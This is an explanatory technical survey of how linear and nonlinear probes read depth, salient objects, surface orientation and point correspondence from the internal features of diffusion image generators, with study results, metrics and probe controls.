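# Depth, geometry and correspondence in diffusion features: from U-Nets to diffusion transformers

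## What are diffusion features, and what does a probe of them show?

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise a little at a time. One neural network, the denoising network, does this at every step. In the process, it computes large arrays of intermediate numbers, called activations. Diffusion features are the activations from one layer at one noise level, used as a description of the image.

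A diffusion network is trained only to separate image from noise. Yet by 2023 researchers could use very simple tools to read from its activations how near each part of a scene is and which region holds the main object. They could also find the point in one photograph that matches a given point in another. Those results came from a network design called the U-Net. Newer generators mostly use transformers, which the survey *Generative Models* (2026) counts as a dominant family of generative architectures. Whether the same things are as easy to read from a transformer depends partly on what one means by a feature and on what a successful reading proves.

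### How a latent diffusion model makes an image

Nearly all large image generators are latent diffusion models, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). A separate network, the autoencoder, compresses an image into a small grid of numbers, called a latent, and can turn a latent back into an image. The denoising network works only on latents, not on pixels. In Stable Diffusion, the open-source text-to-image model built on this design, a 512×512-pixel image becomes a 64×64 grid with four numbers, or channels, at each position.

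To train it, engineers take the latent of a real image, add a chosen amount of noise and ask the network to undo the damage. The classic recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, who applied it to pixels:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x_0 is the clean image or latent, ε is Gaussian noise of the same shape, and ᾱ_t is a number that falls from nearly 1 at timestep t = 1 to nearly 0 at t = 1,000. The squares of the two weights add to one, which keeps the variance steady. The network receives x_t and t and predicts ε, and the training loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true noise. Generation starts from pure noise at t = 1,000. Each step subtracts a scaled portion of the predicted noise, adds a little fresh noise and moves to the next lower timestep. The autoencoder then decodes the finished latent into an image.

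Flow matching replaces the curved schedule with a straight line. In the version that Esser, Kulal and colleagues used for Stable Diffusion 3 in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), t runs from 0 to 1 and

z_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · ε

The network now predicts the velocity v = ε − x_0, the direction of travel along the line, and generation follows the predicted velocity backwards from t = 1 to t = 0. Given z_t and v, the clean latent is z_t − t·v, so a velocity prediction can always be rewritten as a noise prediction. The path and the emphasis of training do change. Esser and colleagues draw the middle noise levels more often, arguing that prediction is hardest there.

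Timestep numbers are not directly comparable between the two formulas, so they have to be matched by the ratio of noise to image, which is √(1 − ᾱ_t)/√ᾱ_t in the classic formula and t/(1 − t) on the straight line. In Ho and colleagues' schedule, step 500 of 1,000 gives the image a weight of about 0.28 and the noise a weight of about 0.96, which corresponds to t ≈ 0.77 on the straight line rather than 0.5. Some papers also reverse the direction of time. *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025) and *JointDiT* (Kwon, Dai and colleagues, 2025) both put the clean image at t = 1.

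### Two kinds of denoising network

A U-Net's encoder shrinks the grid in stages, and its decoder enlarges it again. The narrowest point between them is the bottleneck. (This encoder and decoder are parts of the denoising network, not the autoencoder.) Skip connections carry the encoder's activations directly to the decoder stage of the same resolution, so fine detail doesn't have to pass through the bottleneck. Most of the layers are convolutions, which combine neighbouring positions. Self-attention layers between them let every position draw on every other. The prompt enters through cross-attention, where image positions draw on the vectors of the words.

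*Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) lists the 16 self-attention layers of Stable Diffusion v1. The table shows them alongside DiT-XL/2, the largest model in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022), the paper that named the diffusion transformer (DiT).

| Network | Part | Grid | Channels | Self-attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1, 512-pixel image | Encoder | 64×64, 32×32, 16×16 | 320, 640, 1,280 | 2 at each size |
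| | Bottleneck | 8×8 | 1,280 | 1 |
| | Decoder | 16×16, 32×32, 64×64 | 1,280, 640, 320 | 3 at each size |
| DiT-XL/2, 256-pixel image | Every block | 16×16 | 1,152 | 28 |

A DiT cuts the latent into small square patches and turns each one into a vector, called a token. A 256-pixel image has a 32×32 latent, so 2×2 patches give 256 tokens, which correspond to a 16×16 grid. The tokens pass through a stack of identical blocks, each with a self-attention layer and a feed-forward layer, and the grid size and token width stay the same throughout. Researchers therefore have to find out by experiment which blocks hold which kinds of information, whereas in a U-Net a layer's resolution alone indicates much about its role. A plain DiT also lacks the U-Net's long skip connections, though some variants restore them. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) notes that U-ViT, for example,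 links shallow layers to deep ones.

The network must also know how noisy its input is. DiTs supply this through adaptive layer normalisation, or AdaLN. Ordinary layer normalisation rescales the channels of each token to mean zero and variance one. AdaLN then scales and shifts every channel:

ẑ = (1 + γ) · LayerNorm(z) + β

A small network computes γ and β, one number each per channel, from the timestep and from the class label or prompt. Every token in the image gets the same γ and β. AdaLN therefore cannot add anything about what a particular patch contains, but it can strengthen some channels and damp others. In the variant that Peebles and Xie found best, adaLN-Zero, a third set of numbers α controls how much each block contributes to the running total that passes up the stack:

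z^(k+1) = z^k + α_k · A_k(z^k)

where A_k stands for the computation inside block k. Training starts with α at zero, so that each block at first passes its input through unchanged. U-Nets use adaptive normalisation too, so the mechanism is not peculiar to transformers. But it leaves anyone who extracts features from a DiT with a choice at every block, between the running total z and its normalised, rescaled version ẑ.

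Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, from Black Forest Labs, process text and image together. In Esser and colleagues' design, the words of the prompt also become tokens. Text and image tokens have separate weights, but each block joins the two sequences for the attention step, so information flows in both directions. FLUX.1 begins with blocks of this kind, called double-stream blocks. According to *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025), it then merges the sequences, applies 38 single-stream blocks that use the same weights for both, and discards the text tokens at the end. *Controllable Coupled Image Generation via Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the open version, FLUX.1-dev, has 19 double-stream blocks. Greenberg, who reconstructed the architecture from the public code, puts the width at 3,072 channels. In both models, a summary vector of the prompt also feeds into the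 AdaLN parameters. Because the prompt reaches the image tokens by both routes, anyone reporting an experiment on such a model has to state the prompt used, even if it was empty.

Network design and training method are separate choices. Peebles and Xie, for example, trained their DiTs with the classic noising formula rather than flow matching. FLUX.1 differs from Stable Diffusion v1 in its network, its training method and its autoencoder, which has 16 latent channels instead of four, so the transformer may not be the reason if the two models score differently.

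### Obtaining a feature

A diffusion feature F(I, ℓ, t) depends on the image I, the layer ℓ and the noise level t. It is an h × w × c array, with a vector of c numbers for each position on the layer's grid. For a transformer, researchers drop any text tokens and put the image tokens back on their grid. The prompt and the noise sample also affect the feature, but researchers usually fix the prompt and either average over noise samples or ignore their effect.

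Diffusion features can be recorded while a model generates an image or extracted from an existing one. Chen and colleagues recorded activations at each of 15 denoising steps while Stable Diffusion was generating. Tang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Correspondence from Image Diffusion*, extracted features from existing photographs, which have no generation process to record. They added noise of level t to the photograph, ran the network once and kept the activations of a chosen layer. They repeated this with several draws of noise and averaged the activations. They call the result DIFT, for diffusion features.

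The two procedures measure somewhat different things. When a probe at an early step of generation predicts the depth map of the final picture, it shows that the layout is already set by then. A noised photograph has its layout from the start, so the experiment measures how well the network recovers it through the noise. The labels also come from different sources. A generated image has no true depth, so Chen and colleagues had to take their labels from MiDaS, a network that estimates depth from a single picture, whereas photographs can come with sensor measurements or hand-marked points.

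### Reading a property from a feature

A linear probe is a single linear map, which researchers train on activations while leaving the generator's own weights untouched. For depth, Chen and colleagues use

d̂ = Interp(W · F(I, ℓ, t))

where W holds one weight per channel and Interp enlarges the small map of predictions to the size of the image. For the salient object W has two columns, one for object and one for background, and a softmax turns the two outputs into probabilities. The same W applies at every position. A probe on a 1,280-channel layer therefore has only 1,280 weights for depth, and it has no access to neighbouring positions. If a patch of blank wall gets the right depth, the information about the rest of the room must already be in that patch's own vector.

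Point matching needs no training at all. Given a point p₁ in the first image, the method takes its feature vector and searches the second image for the position with the most similar one:

p₂ = argmax_p cos(F₁(p₁), F₂(p)), with cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It doesn't reweight the channels, while a probe can learn to give a useless channel a weight near zero. This matters for transformers, whose raw features contain a few enormous values, the massive activations that Gan, Tu and colleagues describe in *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (2025). The same layer can pass the probing test and fail the matching test, so whether its information is accessible depends on the tool used to read it.

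### What a probe score shows

A high score on images that the probe has not seen shows that some fixed combination of channels varies with the property. In one respect, this is weaker than showing that the network has discovered depth. When the input is a noised photograph, no layer can hold more information about that photograph than the input did, though a layer can put the information into a more convenient form. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, make the related point that if a representation loses nothing, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from it. The evidence from a probe therefore depends on the probe being simple, and even a simple probe needs controls.

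One control is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. Such a network still passes on much of its input, so the probe may have some success even though the network has learned nothing. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the depth error was about twice as large on the randomised network as on the trained one.

The autoencoder needs to be probed separately because it was trained on many images, and its latent might already expose depth before the denoising network processes it. Chen and colleagues therefore probed an internal layer of the autoencoder at the same denoising steps. Without this comparison, researchers may credit the U-Net or the transformer with information that was already available in the latent. The comparison matters more when two generators have different autoencoders.

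Control labels measure how much a probe can learn by memorisation. Hewitt and Liang, working with language, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the probe to predict it. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on these random labels. For tagging parts of speech, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes have almost the same accuracy on the real task, but the neural network could have achieved nearly all of its accuracy by memorisation.

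Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. In the same study, the first layer of the language model had higher accuracy than the second, 97.2% to 96.6%, but the second was more selective, 31.4 to 26.0. A ranking of a diffusion transformer's blocks by raw probe score could likewise change if selectivity were measured.

An image has no vocabulary, so the control labels must be tied to something else. Position is the obvious choice because depth in photographs depends heavily on it. The bottom of the picture is usually near and the top far. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, uses two controls that would carry over well. One gives every position a fixed random label, which a probe can get right only by recovering the position. The other shuffles the true labels among examples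 at the same position. For depth, that would mean exchanging the values at one grid cell between images. Position would then still predict the average depth, but the values would no longer be linked to the individual scene.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controlled baselines but objects to control labels, because giving each word a random label creates an unnatural task on which the best possible model only memorises. The objection has some force for images too, since a random depth map does not resemble any scene.

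A probe may also rely on a correlate of the property instead of the property itself, and random labels don't address this problem. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports a synthetic test in which the representation did not contain the concept. Probe accuracy was about 50%, or chance, when the concept was uncorrelated with the model's main task, and rose as the correlation increased. Depth has many correlates, including height in the image, colour and sharp edges.

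You, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RegimeVGGT*, show how to deal with the obvious ones. Their subject is VGGT, a transformer that reconstructs 3D scenes from several photographs and is not a diffusion model. They fit one linear probe to the network's activations and another to six plain facts about each patch, namely its row and column, its red, green and blue values and its edge strength. Then they subtract:

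R²_resid = R²_full − R²_ctrl

R² is the share of the variation in depth that a probe accounts for, so the difference measures how much the activations add beyond those cues. A permutation test with 200 shuffles checks that the full score is not due to chance. Neither step removes subtler correlates of depth, such as the typical distance of a sofa.

Controls of this kind do not show that the generator uses what the probe finds. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes the disconnect between the probe and the original model as a main limitation of probing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, then following up with interventions. In an intervention, researchers change the activations during generation and check whether the picture changes as predicted.

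A low probe score may mean that the layer lacks the information, or that it holds the information in a form a linear map cannot extract.

### The measures

Probing studies most often score depth predictions by root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and true depth across pixels. A lower RMSE is better. For surface direction, they usually measure the angle in degrees between the predicted and true perpendiculars to the surface.

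The Dice coefficient compares two masks A and B, such as a predicted and a reference outline of the salient object:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The score is 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks that do not overlap. Two masks of 1,000 pixels each that share 850 score 0.85. Salient objects tend to be near the middle of the picture, so a probe that always guessed a central blob would score well above zero.

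The percentage of correct keypoints (PCK) measures accuracy in semantic correspondence, the matching of like parts on different objects. A match counts as correct if it lies within α · max(h, w) pixels of the true point, where h and w are the height and width of the object's bounding box or, in some papers, of the whole image. At the usual threshold α = 0.10, a match can be off by up to 20 pixels if the object's box is 200 pixels on its longer side. If the threshold is based on the image instead, and the image is 500 pixels on its longer side, the match can be off by up to 50 pixels.

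PCK scores also depend on how they are averaged. Tang and colleagues noticed that some papers compute PCK for each image and average the results, while others pool all the points in the dataset. On the benchmark SPair-71k, their features score 52.9 per image and 59.5 per point, or 57.7 if one averages the per-point scores over the 18 object categories. A gap of six or seven points between two papers may therefore be due entirely to the averaging method.

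Geometric correspondence, the matching of the same physical point in two views, allows a stricter test. Two views of a flat surface are related by a homography, a 3×3 matrix that maps each point in one view to its position in the other. The HPatches benchmark provides image pairs with their true homographies. Researchers match points between the two images, fit a homography to the matches and measure how far it places the image's corners from their true positions. Homography accuracy is the share of pairs in which this error is below a limit of 1, 3 or 5 pixels. The fitting step normally discards matches that disagree with the rest, so a feature can score well despite many bad matches if its good ones are precise.

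RMSE needs the most care when comparing papers. MiDaS outputs relative inverse depth, a unitless number proportional to one over the distance, so an RMSE of 0.5 on its scale does not correspond to a fixed distance. On a dataset with depth from sensors, the same RMSE can mean half a metre. Converting between the two requires the missing scale. Inverse depth also weights errors differently, since it changes far more with a metre of error close to the camera than with a metre of error at the back of the room. Other papers avoid RMSE. Kwon and colleagues, for example, report AbsRel, the average error as a fraction of the true depth, and δ₁, the share of pixels whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the truth. These metrics can rank a U-Net against a transformer only if both were scored on the same images with the same labels.

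## What do U-Net features encode about depth, saliency and surfaces?

In 2023 Chen and colleagues showed that a linear probe could read depth and the salient object from the U-Net of Stable Diffusion v1, although the model had trained only on 2D images without depth labels. Over the following year, other groups used different tools to probe Stable Diffusion on real photographs and confirmed that its features contain a good deal of information about depth and surfaces. They also compared it with other networks and found that some that don't generate images do as well or better, and that the features stop matching when the camera moves far around an object.

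### Linear probes on generated images

Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 images with Stable Diffusion v1.4, using 15 denoising steps and a different prompt for each. They discarded sexual and violent content, visibly corrupted pictures (about a tenth of the total) and pictures with little or no depth, such as black-and-white comic art. They used MiDaS to estimate the depth in each remaining picture and the TRACER network to mask its most eye-catching object. After dropping the pictures in which TRACER found no object, they had 617 left and used 246 to train the probes and 371 to test them.

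They trained a separate probe for each of the 16 self-attention layers at each of the 15 steps, 240 for depth and 240 for the salient object. The labels came from the finished picture, so a probe at step 2 had to predict the final layout when the picture was still almost entirely noise.

| Source of the activations | Dice, step 5 | RMSE, step 5 | Dice, step 15 | RMSE, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
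| Trained U-Net, average of the decoder's self-attention layers | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder, self-attention layer | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| U-Net with random weights, best result | – | – | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The two failures in the table help to interpret the trained U-Net's RMSE of 0.47 on MiDaS's unitless scale. The randomised U-Net and the autoencoder at step 5 have almost the same error, 0.95 and 0.96, which is probably close to the error of a probe that predicts the same depth everywhere. If so, the probes on the trained U-Net account for about three quarters of the variation in depth, since 1 − (0.47/0.95)² is about 0.76. Some of that may be due to position in the picture, because a probe given only position would do better than a constant, and Chen and colleagues did not report one.

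Nearly all of the improvement came in the first five steps. At step 2 the probe could already outline the salient object, while TRACER found nothing in the image decoded at that step. At step 5 the depth probe recovered the layout of a hotel room, which MiDaS could not recover from the decoded images until step 11. These comparisons somewhat favor the probes, because Chen and colleagues trained a separate probe for each step, at that step's noise level, whereas MiDaS and TRACER were trained on clean photographs.

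The autoencoder is a fairer comparison because it too had a probe for each step. Its failure at step 5 suggests that the U-Net does more than pass on depth information that was already easy to read in the latent. But unlike the autoencoder, the U-Net also receives the prompt, and the words "hotel room" alone give some information about where the walls and floor will be. A linear probe on the noisy latent, with the prompt supplied separately, would have shown how much of the gap is due to the text. By step 15 the latent is clean, and the autoencoder reaches a Dice score of 0.71 for the salient object but still does badly on depth. The evidence that the U-Net itself makes the property accessible is therefore stronger for depth than for saliency.

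### One probe, step by step

Three self-attention layers in the decoder work on a 16×16 grid. For one picture at one step, the activations of the first are a 16×16×1,280 array, or 256 vectors of 1,280 numbers each. The depth probe has 1,280 weights. It multiplies each number in a vector by its weight and adds up the products to get one depth value. It uses the same weights at all 256 positions.

The result is a 16×16 depth map. The picture has 512×512 pixels, so the probe enlarges the map 32 times in each direction by interpolation, and each predicted value covers a block of 1,024 pixels. During training, Chen and colleagues compared the enlarged map with MiDaS's map and adjusted the weights to reduce the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones. The 246 training pictures provide 256 vectors each, or 62,976 in total, which is far too many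 for a probe with 1,280 weights to memorise, even though neighbouring positions are similar. At the last step, this layer's probe had an RMSE of 0.474.

Chen and colleagues also tried penalising abrupt changes in predicted depth, a common practice in depth estimation, but this raised the error to 0.501. Depth changes little between adjacent pixels, but neighbouring cells of the small grid are 32 pixels apart, and depth often jumps over that distance, for example from a chair to the wall behind it.

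The saliency probe enlarges its "object" and "background" score maps by interpolation, then chooses the higher score at each pixel. The outline can therefore run between grid positions, wherever the two scores cross. This helps explain how masks from a coarse grid could show people's limbs and chair legs.

The convolutional layers of the same U-Net gave generally weaker results. Their scores began to improve only where the network had shrunk the grid to 8×8, so that a 3×3 filter covered a large part of the picture. Chen and colleagues suggest that estimating depth requires information from the whole scene, which self-attention can gather in one step. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Many of the convolutional layers also receive input from earlier attention layers, so their small filters may not fully explain the weaker results. The result made transformers a natural place to look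 for the same information, since they have attention in every block.

### The labels, and a nonlinear reading of depth

Every score in this experiment measures agreement with another network. If MiDaS misjudged a generated picture and the probe made the same mistake, the mistake was scored as correct. MiDaS was trained on photographs and may rely on shortcuts such as height in the image, in which case a probe could score well by learning the same shortcut. Chen and colleagues also removed 383 of the 1,000 pictures, partly because the labels would have been unreliable, so their results apply to well-formed pictures with an obvious main object.

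Kim, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *DAG*, independently found depth information in a different U-Net at about the same time. Generated rooms often had impossible geometry, so they wanted to read the depth during generation and use it to steer the model towards more plausible geometry. They used ADM, a model that generates bedrooms directly as pixels. For each pixel, they joined the activations from five blocks of the U-Net's decoder into one vector and gave it, along with the timestep, to a small neural network that predicted the pixel's depth.

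A hundred labelled pictures were enough to train this depth predictor, and a thousand improved it only marginally. Its predictions were useless at timesteps of 800 and above, out of 1,000. When Kim and colleagues steered generation with the predicted depth, the depth maps of generated bedrooms became more like those of real ones, as measured by a distance between the two sets of maps, which fell from 15.71 to 13.93. But their labels came from DPT, another depth estimator, so their study has the same weakness as that of Chen and colleagues.

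Chen and colleagues describe Kim and colleagues' finding as a nonlinear representation of depth and their own as a simpler, linear one. This goes a little beyond the evidence, because Kim and colleagues used a nonlinear reader and their main experiments include no linear one for comparison. Depth in ADM may also have been linearly readable. Together, the two studies show that depth is accessible in both a pixel model of bedrooms and a latent model with text prompts, so its presence does not depend on Stable Diffusion's autoencoder or captions.

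### Relations between regions of a photograph

Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, avoided estimated labels by using real photographs that people or sensors had annotated. They also chose a simpler task than predicting a depth for every pixel. Their classifier takes two marked regions, A and B, and outputs yes or no, which for depth means whether A is farther away than B. The photographs for the depth task came from NYUv2, a collection of indoor scenes recorded with a Kinect depth camera.

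Zhan and colleagues extract activations as Tang and colleagues did for DIFT, with an empty prompt and eight noise samples. They enlarge the activations to the size of the photograph and average them over each region, which gives a vector v_A and a vector v_B. A linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary, then computes

answer = sign(wᵀ(v_A − v_B) + b)

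where w holds one weight per channel and b is a constant. Apart from that constant, the rule gives each region a score wᵀv and answers yes if A's score is higher. It is therefore close to the linear depth probe, except that it has to get only the order right.

Some relations, such as being on the same plane, are symmetric. For these, Zhan and colleagues replace v_A − v_B with the absolute difference |v_A − v_B|, taken channel by channel. The classifier then learns which channels must have similar values in v_A and v_B for the answer to be yes. The test is still simple, but the absolute value is nonlinear, so a good score does not mean that "being on the same plane" corresponds to a direction in the features.

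For each relation, they trained a classifier on 400 photographs, used another 100 to choose the layer and noise level, and tested on up to 1,000 more. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, meaning the percent chance that the classifier ranks a random true pair above a random false one, so guessing scores 50. The table compares Stable Diffusion with DINOv2, a transformer trained on images without labels, and OpenCLIP, which was trained to match images with their captions.

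| Question | Stable Diffusion | DINOv2 | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are A and B on the same plane? | 96.3 | 94.5 | 92.3 |
| Are they on perpendicular planes? | 86.0 | 82.1 | 71.8 |
| Are they made of the same material? | 83.6 | 83.5 | 78.7 |
| Does B support A? | 92.1 | 92.8 | 90.6 |
| Are they an object and its shadow? | 95.4 | 95.8 | 94.9 |
| Are they parts of one object that something in front divides? | 84.8 | 84.4 | 81.2 |
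| Is A farther away than B? | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

Depth is the least informative row in the table because all three networks are nearly perfect, and even VQGAN, an older image generator that came last on every question, scored 91.8. Zhan and colleagues used a pair of regions only if one was at least 1.2 times as far away as the other, because people find smaller differences hard to judge. They did not report how well height in the picture alone would predict which region is farther away.

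The rows about planes, which are the ones that bear on surfaces, separate the networks more clearly. On perpendicular planes, Stable Diffusion is about four points ahead of DINOv2 and 14 ahead of OpenCLIP. On the other questions, Stable Diffusion and DINOv2 are within a point of each other. To recognise perpendicular planes, the classifier needs information about which way each surface faces, because a wall and a tabletop can be any colour and at any distance from the camera.

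Zhan and colleagues describe material and divided objects as weaknesses of both networks. They say the information may be missing, or it may take more than a linear classifier to extract it. The protocol also helps every network considerably by providing regions that human annotators have outlined, which a depth probe like the one Chen and colleagues used does not have.

### A larger probe and real distances

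In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (Probe3D), El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) returned to predicting depth at every pixel, but with measured distances and a much stronger probe. They objected to the usual preference for linear probes. If a network recognises cats and dogs, one expects a flat boundary between the two groups in its features, because classification calls for one. The researchers saw no comparable reason to expect depth or surface direction to be a linear function of the activations. The information might also be spread over several layers, and then no probe on a single layer would find all of it.

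Their probe is a small convolutional decoder modelled on that of DPT. For Stable Diffusion it takes activations from the first three of the four stages of the U-Net's decoder, brings them together and predicts a value for each pixel. For indoor depth it divides the range from 0 to 10 metres into 256 bins and assigns a probability p_i to each. The predicted depth is the average of the bin centres c_i, weighted by these probabilities:

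d̂ = Σ p_i · c_i

For surface direction, the decoder outputs the three components of a vector perpendicular to the surface and a fourth number for its uncertainty, which reduces the penalty for errors in ambiguous places. El Banani and colleagues trained the decoder for ten passes through the training images and left the network under study unchanged.

A probe like this can combine neighbouring positions, so a good score is weaker evidence that depth is accessible. The score still depends on the features, because the same decoder fails on some networks. With CLIP's features, it produced blurred maps that showed little more than that floors are close. If the decoder could work out depth by itself from any reasonable description of a picture, it should have succeeded with CLIP too.

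The tests used scenes from NYUv2 and single objects from NAVI, which has a few dozen objects photographed in many poses and surroundings. Objects are a useful check because rules such as "floors point up" do not help with a toy car lying on its side. NAVI's depth values are not in metres but run from 0 at the object's nearest point to 1 at its farthest. The figures below are for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and base-size transformers. Besides DINOv2 and CLIP, the table includes iBOT, another transformer trained without labels, and DeiT III, trained to classify images.

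| Network | NYUv2 depth: within factor 1.25 | NYUv2 depth: RMSE | NAVI depth: within factor 1.25 | NYUv2 surfaces: RMSE | NAVI surfaces: RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 93.4% | 0.33 m | 68.8% | 22.4° | 25.3° |
| DeiT III | 86.9% | 0.42 m | 59.7% | 29.4° | 32.5° |
| iBOT | 83.9% | 0.46 m | 57.1% | 26.9° | 28.3° |
| Stable Diffusion | 82.6% | 0.48 m | 51.9% | 24.7° | 27.9° |
| CLIP | 52.1% | 0.95 m | 25.0% | 35.3° | 39.6° |

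The 0.48 m for Stable Diffusion cannot be compared with the 0.47 of Chen and colleagues, which is on MiDaS's scale.

El Banani and colleagues call Stable Diffusion a close second to DINOv2. This is true for surfaces, where it has the second-lowest error of the base-size models on both datasets. But in the depth results in their appendix, it ranks behind DeiT III and iBOT, and well behind DINOv2. DeiT III is second on depth but does poorly on surfaces, although depth and surface scores had correlations above 0.82 across all the models in the study. Within DINOv2, the errors on the two tasks had a correlation of only 0.13 across pixels, so the probe often got a point's distance right and its orientation wrong, or the reverse.

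The ranking makes it harder to conclude from the earlier work that diffusion models learn about depth because generating convincing scenes requires it. DINOv2 and DeiT III also have features rich in depth, and neither was trained to generate images. Learning to generate images is apparently one way to get such features, but for depth it was not the best. The comparison isn't strict, because El Banani and colleagues used published models with different training data, as they acknowledge. However, Stable Diffusion and one version of CLIP were both trained on LAION and performed very differently, which suggests that training data alone does not explain the ranking.

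### From one view to two

A network may represent the visible surface well but give the same point different features when it is seen from another angle, so El Banani and colleagues also tested geometric correspondence. They matched points by feature similarity, kept the 1,000 matches that were most clearly better than the second-best candidate, and counted how many fell close enough to the true point.

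The table gives the share of correct matches on NAVI for different angles between the two views, using each network's best overall layer.

| Network | 0–30° | 30–60° | 60–90° | 90–120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 91.2% | 58.9% | 25.7% | 11.1% |
| DINOv2 | 90.6% | 69.3% | 45.9% | 32.0% |
| CLIP | 42.3% | 26.2% | 16.2% | 10.7% |

On objects, Stable Diffusion matches points as well as DINOv2 when the viewing angle changes little. Beyond 90 degrees it gets only about one match in nine right, no better than CLIP, whose features hardly work for matching at any angle. On pairs of indoor views from the ScanNet dataset, Stable Diffusion was the best of all the models when the camera had turned by less than 15 degrees, with 66.4% of matches correct. It was still ahead of DINOv2 between 30 and 60 degrees, with 31.0%. Past 60 degrees it fell to 8.4%, but no model reached 15%. Stable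 Diffusion's sharp decline relative to DINOv2 therefore occurs more on objects than on indoor scenes.

El Banani and colleagues checked matches between pictures of different chairs from SPair-71k, on which people had marked the corresponding parts. The matches were mostly right when the chairs faced the same way. When they faced different ways, Stable Diffusion still matched legs with legs and seat corners with seat corners, but often the wrong leg or corner. The features seemed to combine the kind of part with its place in the picture, as in "the chair leg on the right". The researchers suspect a link with the Janus problem, in which 3D models built with the help of image generators come out with several faces.

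This is good evidence that the features change with the viewpoint, but weaker evidence that the U-Net contains no viewpoint-independent description at all. The test uses cosine similarity, so it would miss a few channels that stay constant as the camera moves among many that change. One of the failures in the study also involved an eagle that was only rotated within the picture. A feature can fail that test because it is sensitive to orientation in the image, even if it encodes 3D shape correctly. Still, a good depth map from a single photograph does not prove that a network represents a solid scene.

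### What later probing confirmed and revised

Later work asked which clues in a picture the networks pick up. People judge depth from a single image by such things as shadows, perspective and one object blocking another. Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024), in *DepthCues*, built a test for each of six clues and applied them to 20 networks:

- For height in the image, the probe estimates the line of the horizon.
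- For light, it decides whether a shadow belongs to a given object.
- For occlusion, it decides whether something partly hides an object.
- For perspective, it finds the point at which parallel lines meet.
- For size, it decides which of two objects is larger in reality.
- For texture, it decides which of two patches on a patterned surface is closer.

Stable Diffusion finished in the top five overall, and Depth Anything v2, which was trained specifically to estimate depth, came first. Networks that did well on the clues also tended to estimate depth well, which fits the idea that they use the same kind of information as people do when judging depth. But no network did well on all six clues, and recent networks trained on single images were weak on texture. In this last test, the researchers flipped the images at random so that the higher patch was not always the farther one. Zhan and colleagues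 did not include this safeguard in their depth question.

Danier and colleagues used small neural networks as probes because these beat linear ones, which seems to support El Banani and colleagues. But a nonlinear probe can score better for more than one reason. In *Probing the 3D Object-Level Understanding of Pre-Trained Detection Transformers*, Kim, Samplawski and Marlin (2026) probed networks that had learned only to draw 2D boxes around objects and name them. As a control, they gave the same probes only the position and size of the box. The results for one of these networks, DETR, on cars in synthetic street scenes were as follows.

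| Input to the probe | Linear probe: average error | Small neural network: average error |
|---|---|---|
| Box only | 4.27 m | 1.02 m |
| DETR's internal vector for the object | 1.01 m | 0.54 m |

With only four numbers describing the box, the neural network did as well as the linear probe did with the whole internal vector. The reason is probably simple geometry. In a camera image, an object's apparent height h is proportional to its real height H divided by its distance D, so for a camera constant f,

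D = f · H / h and 1/D = h / (f · H)

For cars of similar size, distance is therefore inversely proportional to apparent height, so a linear map can compute inverse distance from height but not distance itself. Chen and colleagues trained their linear probes on MiDaS's output, which is inverse depth, while El Banani and colleagues predicted metres. Some of the disagreement about whether networks represent depth linearly may be due to this difference in labels. The box control also shows how much a nonlinear probe can achieve with crude cues, though both probes did clearly better with DETR's internal vector than with the box. DETR doesn't generate images, so this is another sign that image generators aren't the only models with features rich in depth information.

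A U-Net trained for a different purpose provides some further evidence that these features encode surfaces. In one experiment, *Generative Perception of Shape and Material from Differential Motion* (2025) trained a small diffusion U-Net to predict only albedo, the colour of a surface without the effects of light and shade. Convolutional probes trained on 10,000 examples then recovered plausible surface directions from its intermediate layers. This makes sense, because knowing how a surface is tilted helps a network separate paint from shading. But the evidence consists of example pictures rather than scores, and the probes were again nonlinear.

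Zhan and colleagues, El Banani and colleagues, and Danier and colleagues concentrated on geometry and physical relations and did no comparable follow-up on saliency. The Dice score of 0.85 therefore still depends on one set of generated images and on TRACER's predictions of what is salient.

The early experiments on photographs may also have underestimated the U-Net. *CleanDIFT* (Stracke, Baumann and colleagues, 2024) compared the activations for a noised photograph with those for the noise alone. Even at timestep 261, a fairly low noise level that Tang and colleagues had used, the noise accounted for a substantial part of the variation in the features, so a probe has to find depth despite it. Averaging over several noise samples did not fully solve the problem, because each sample still hides some of the photograph.

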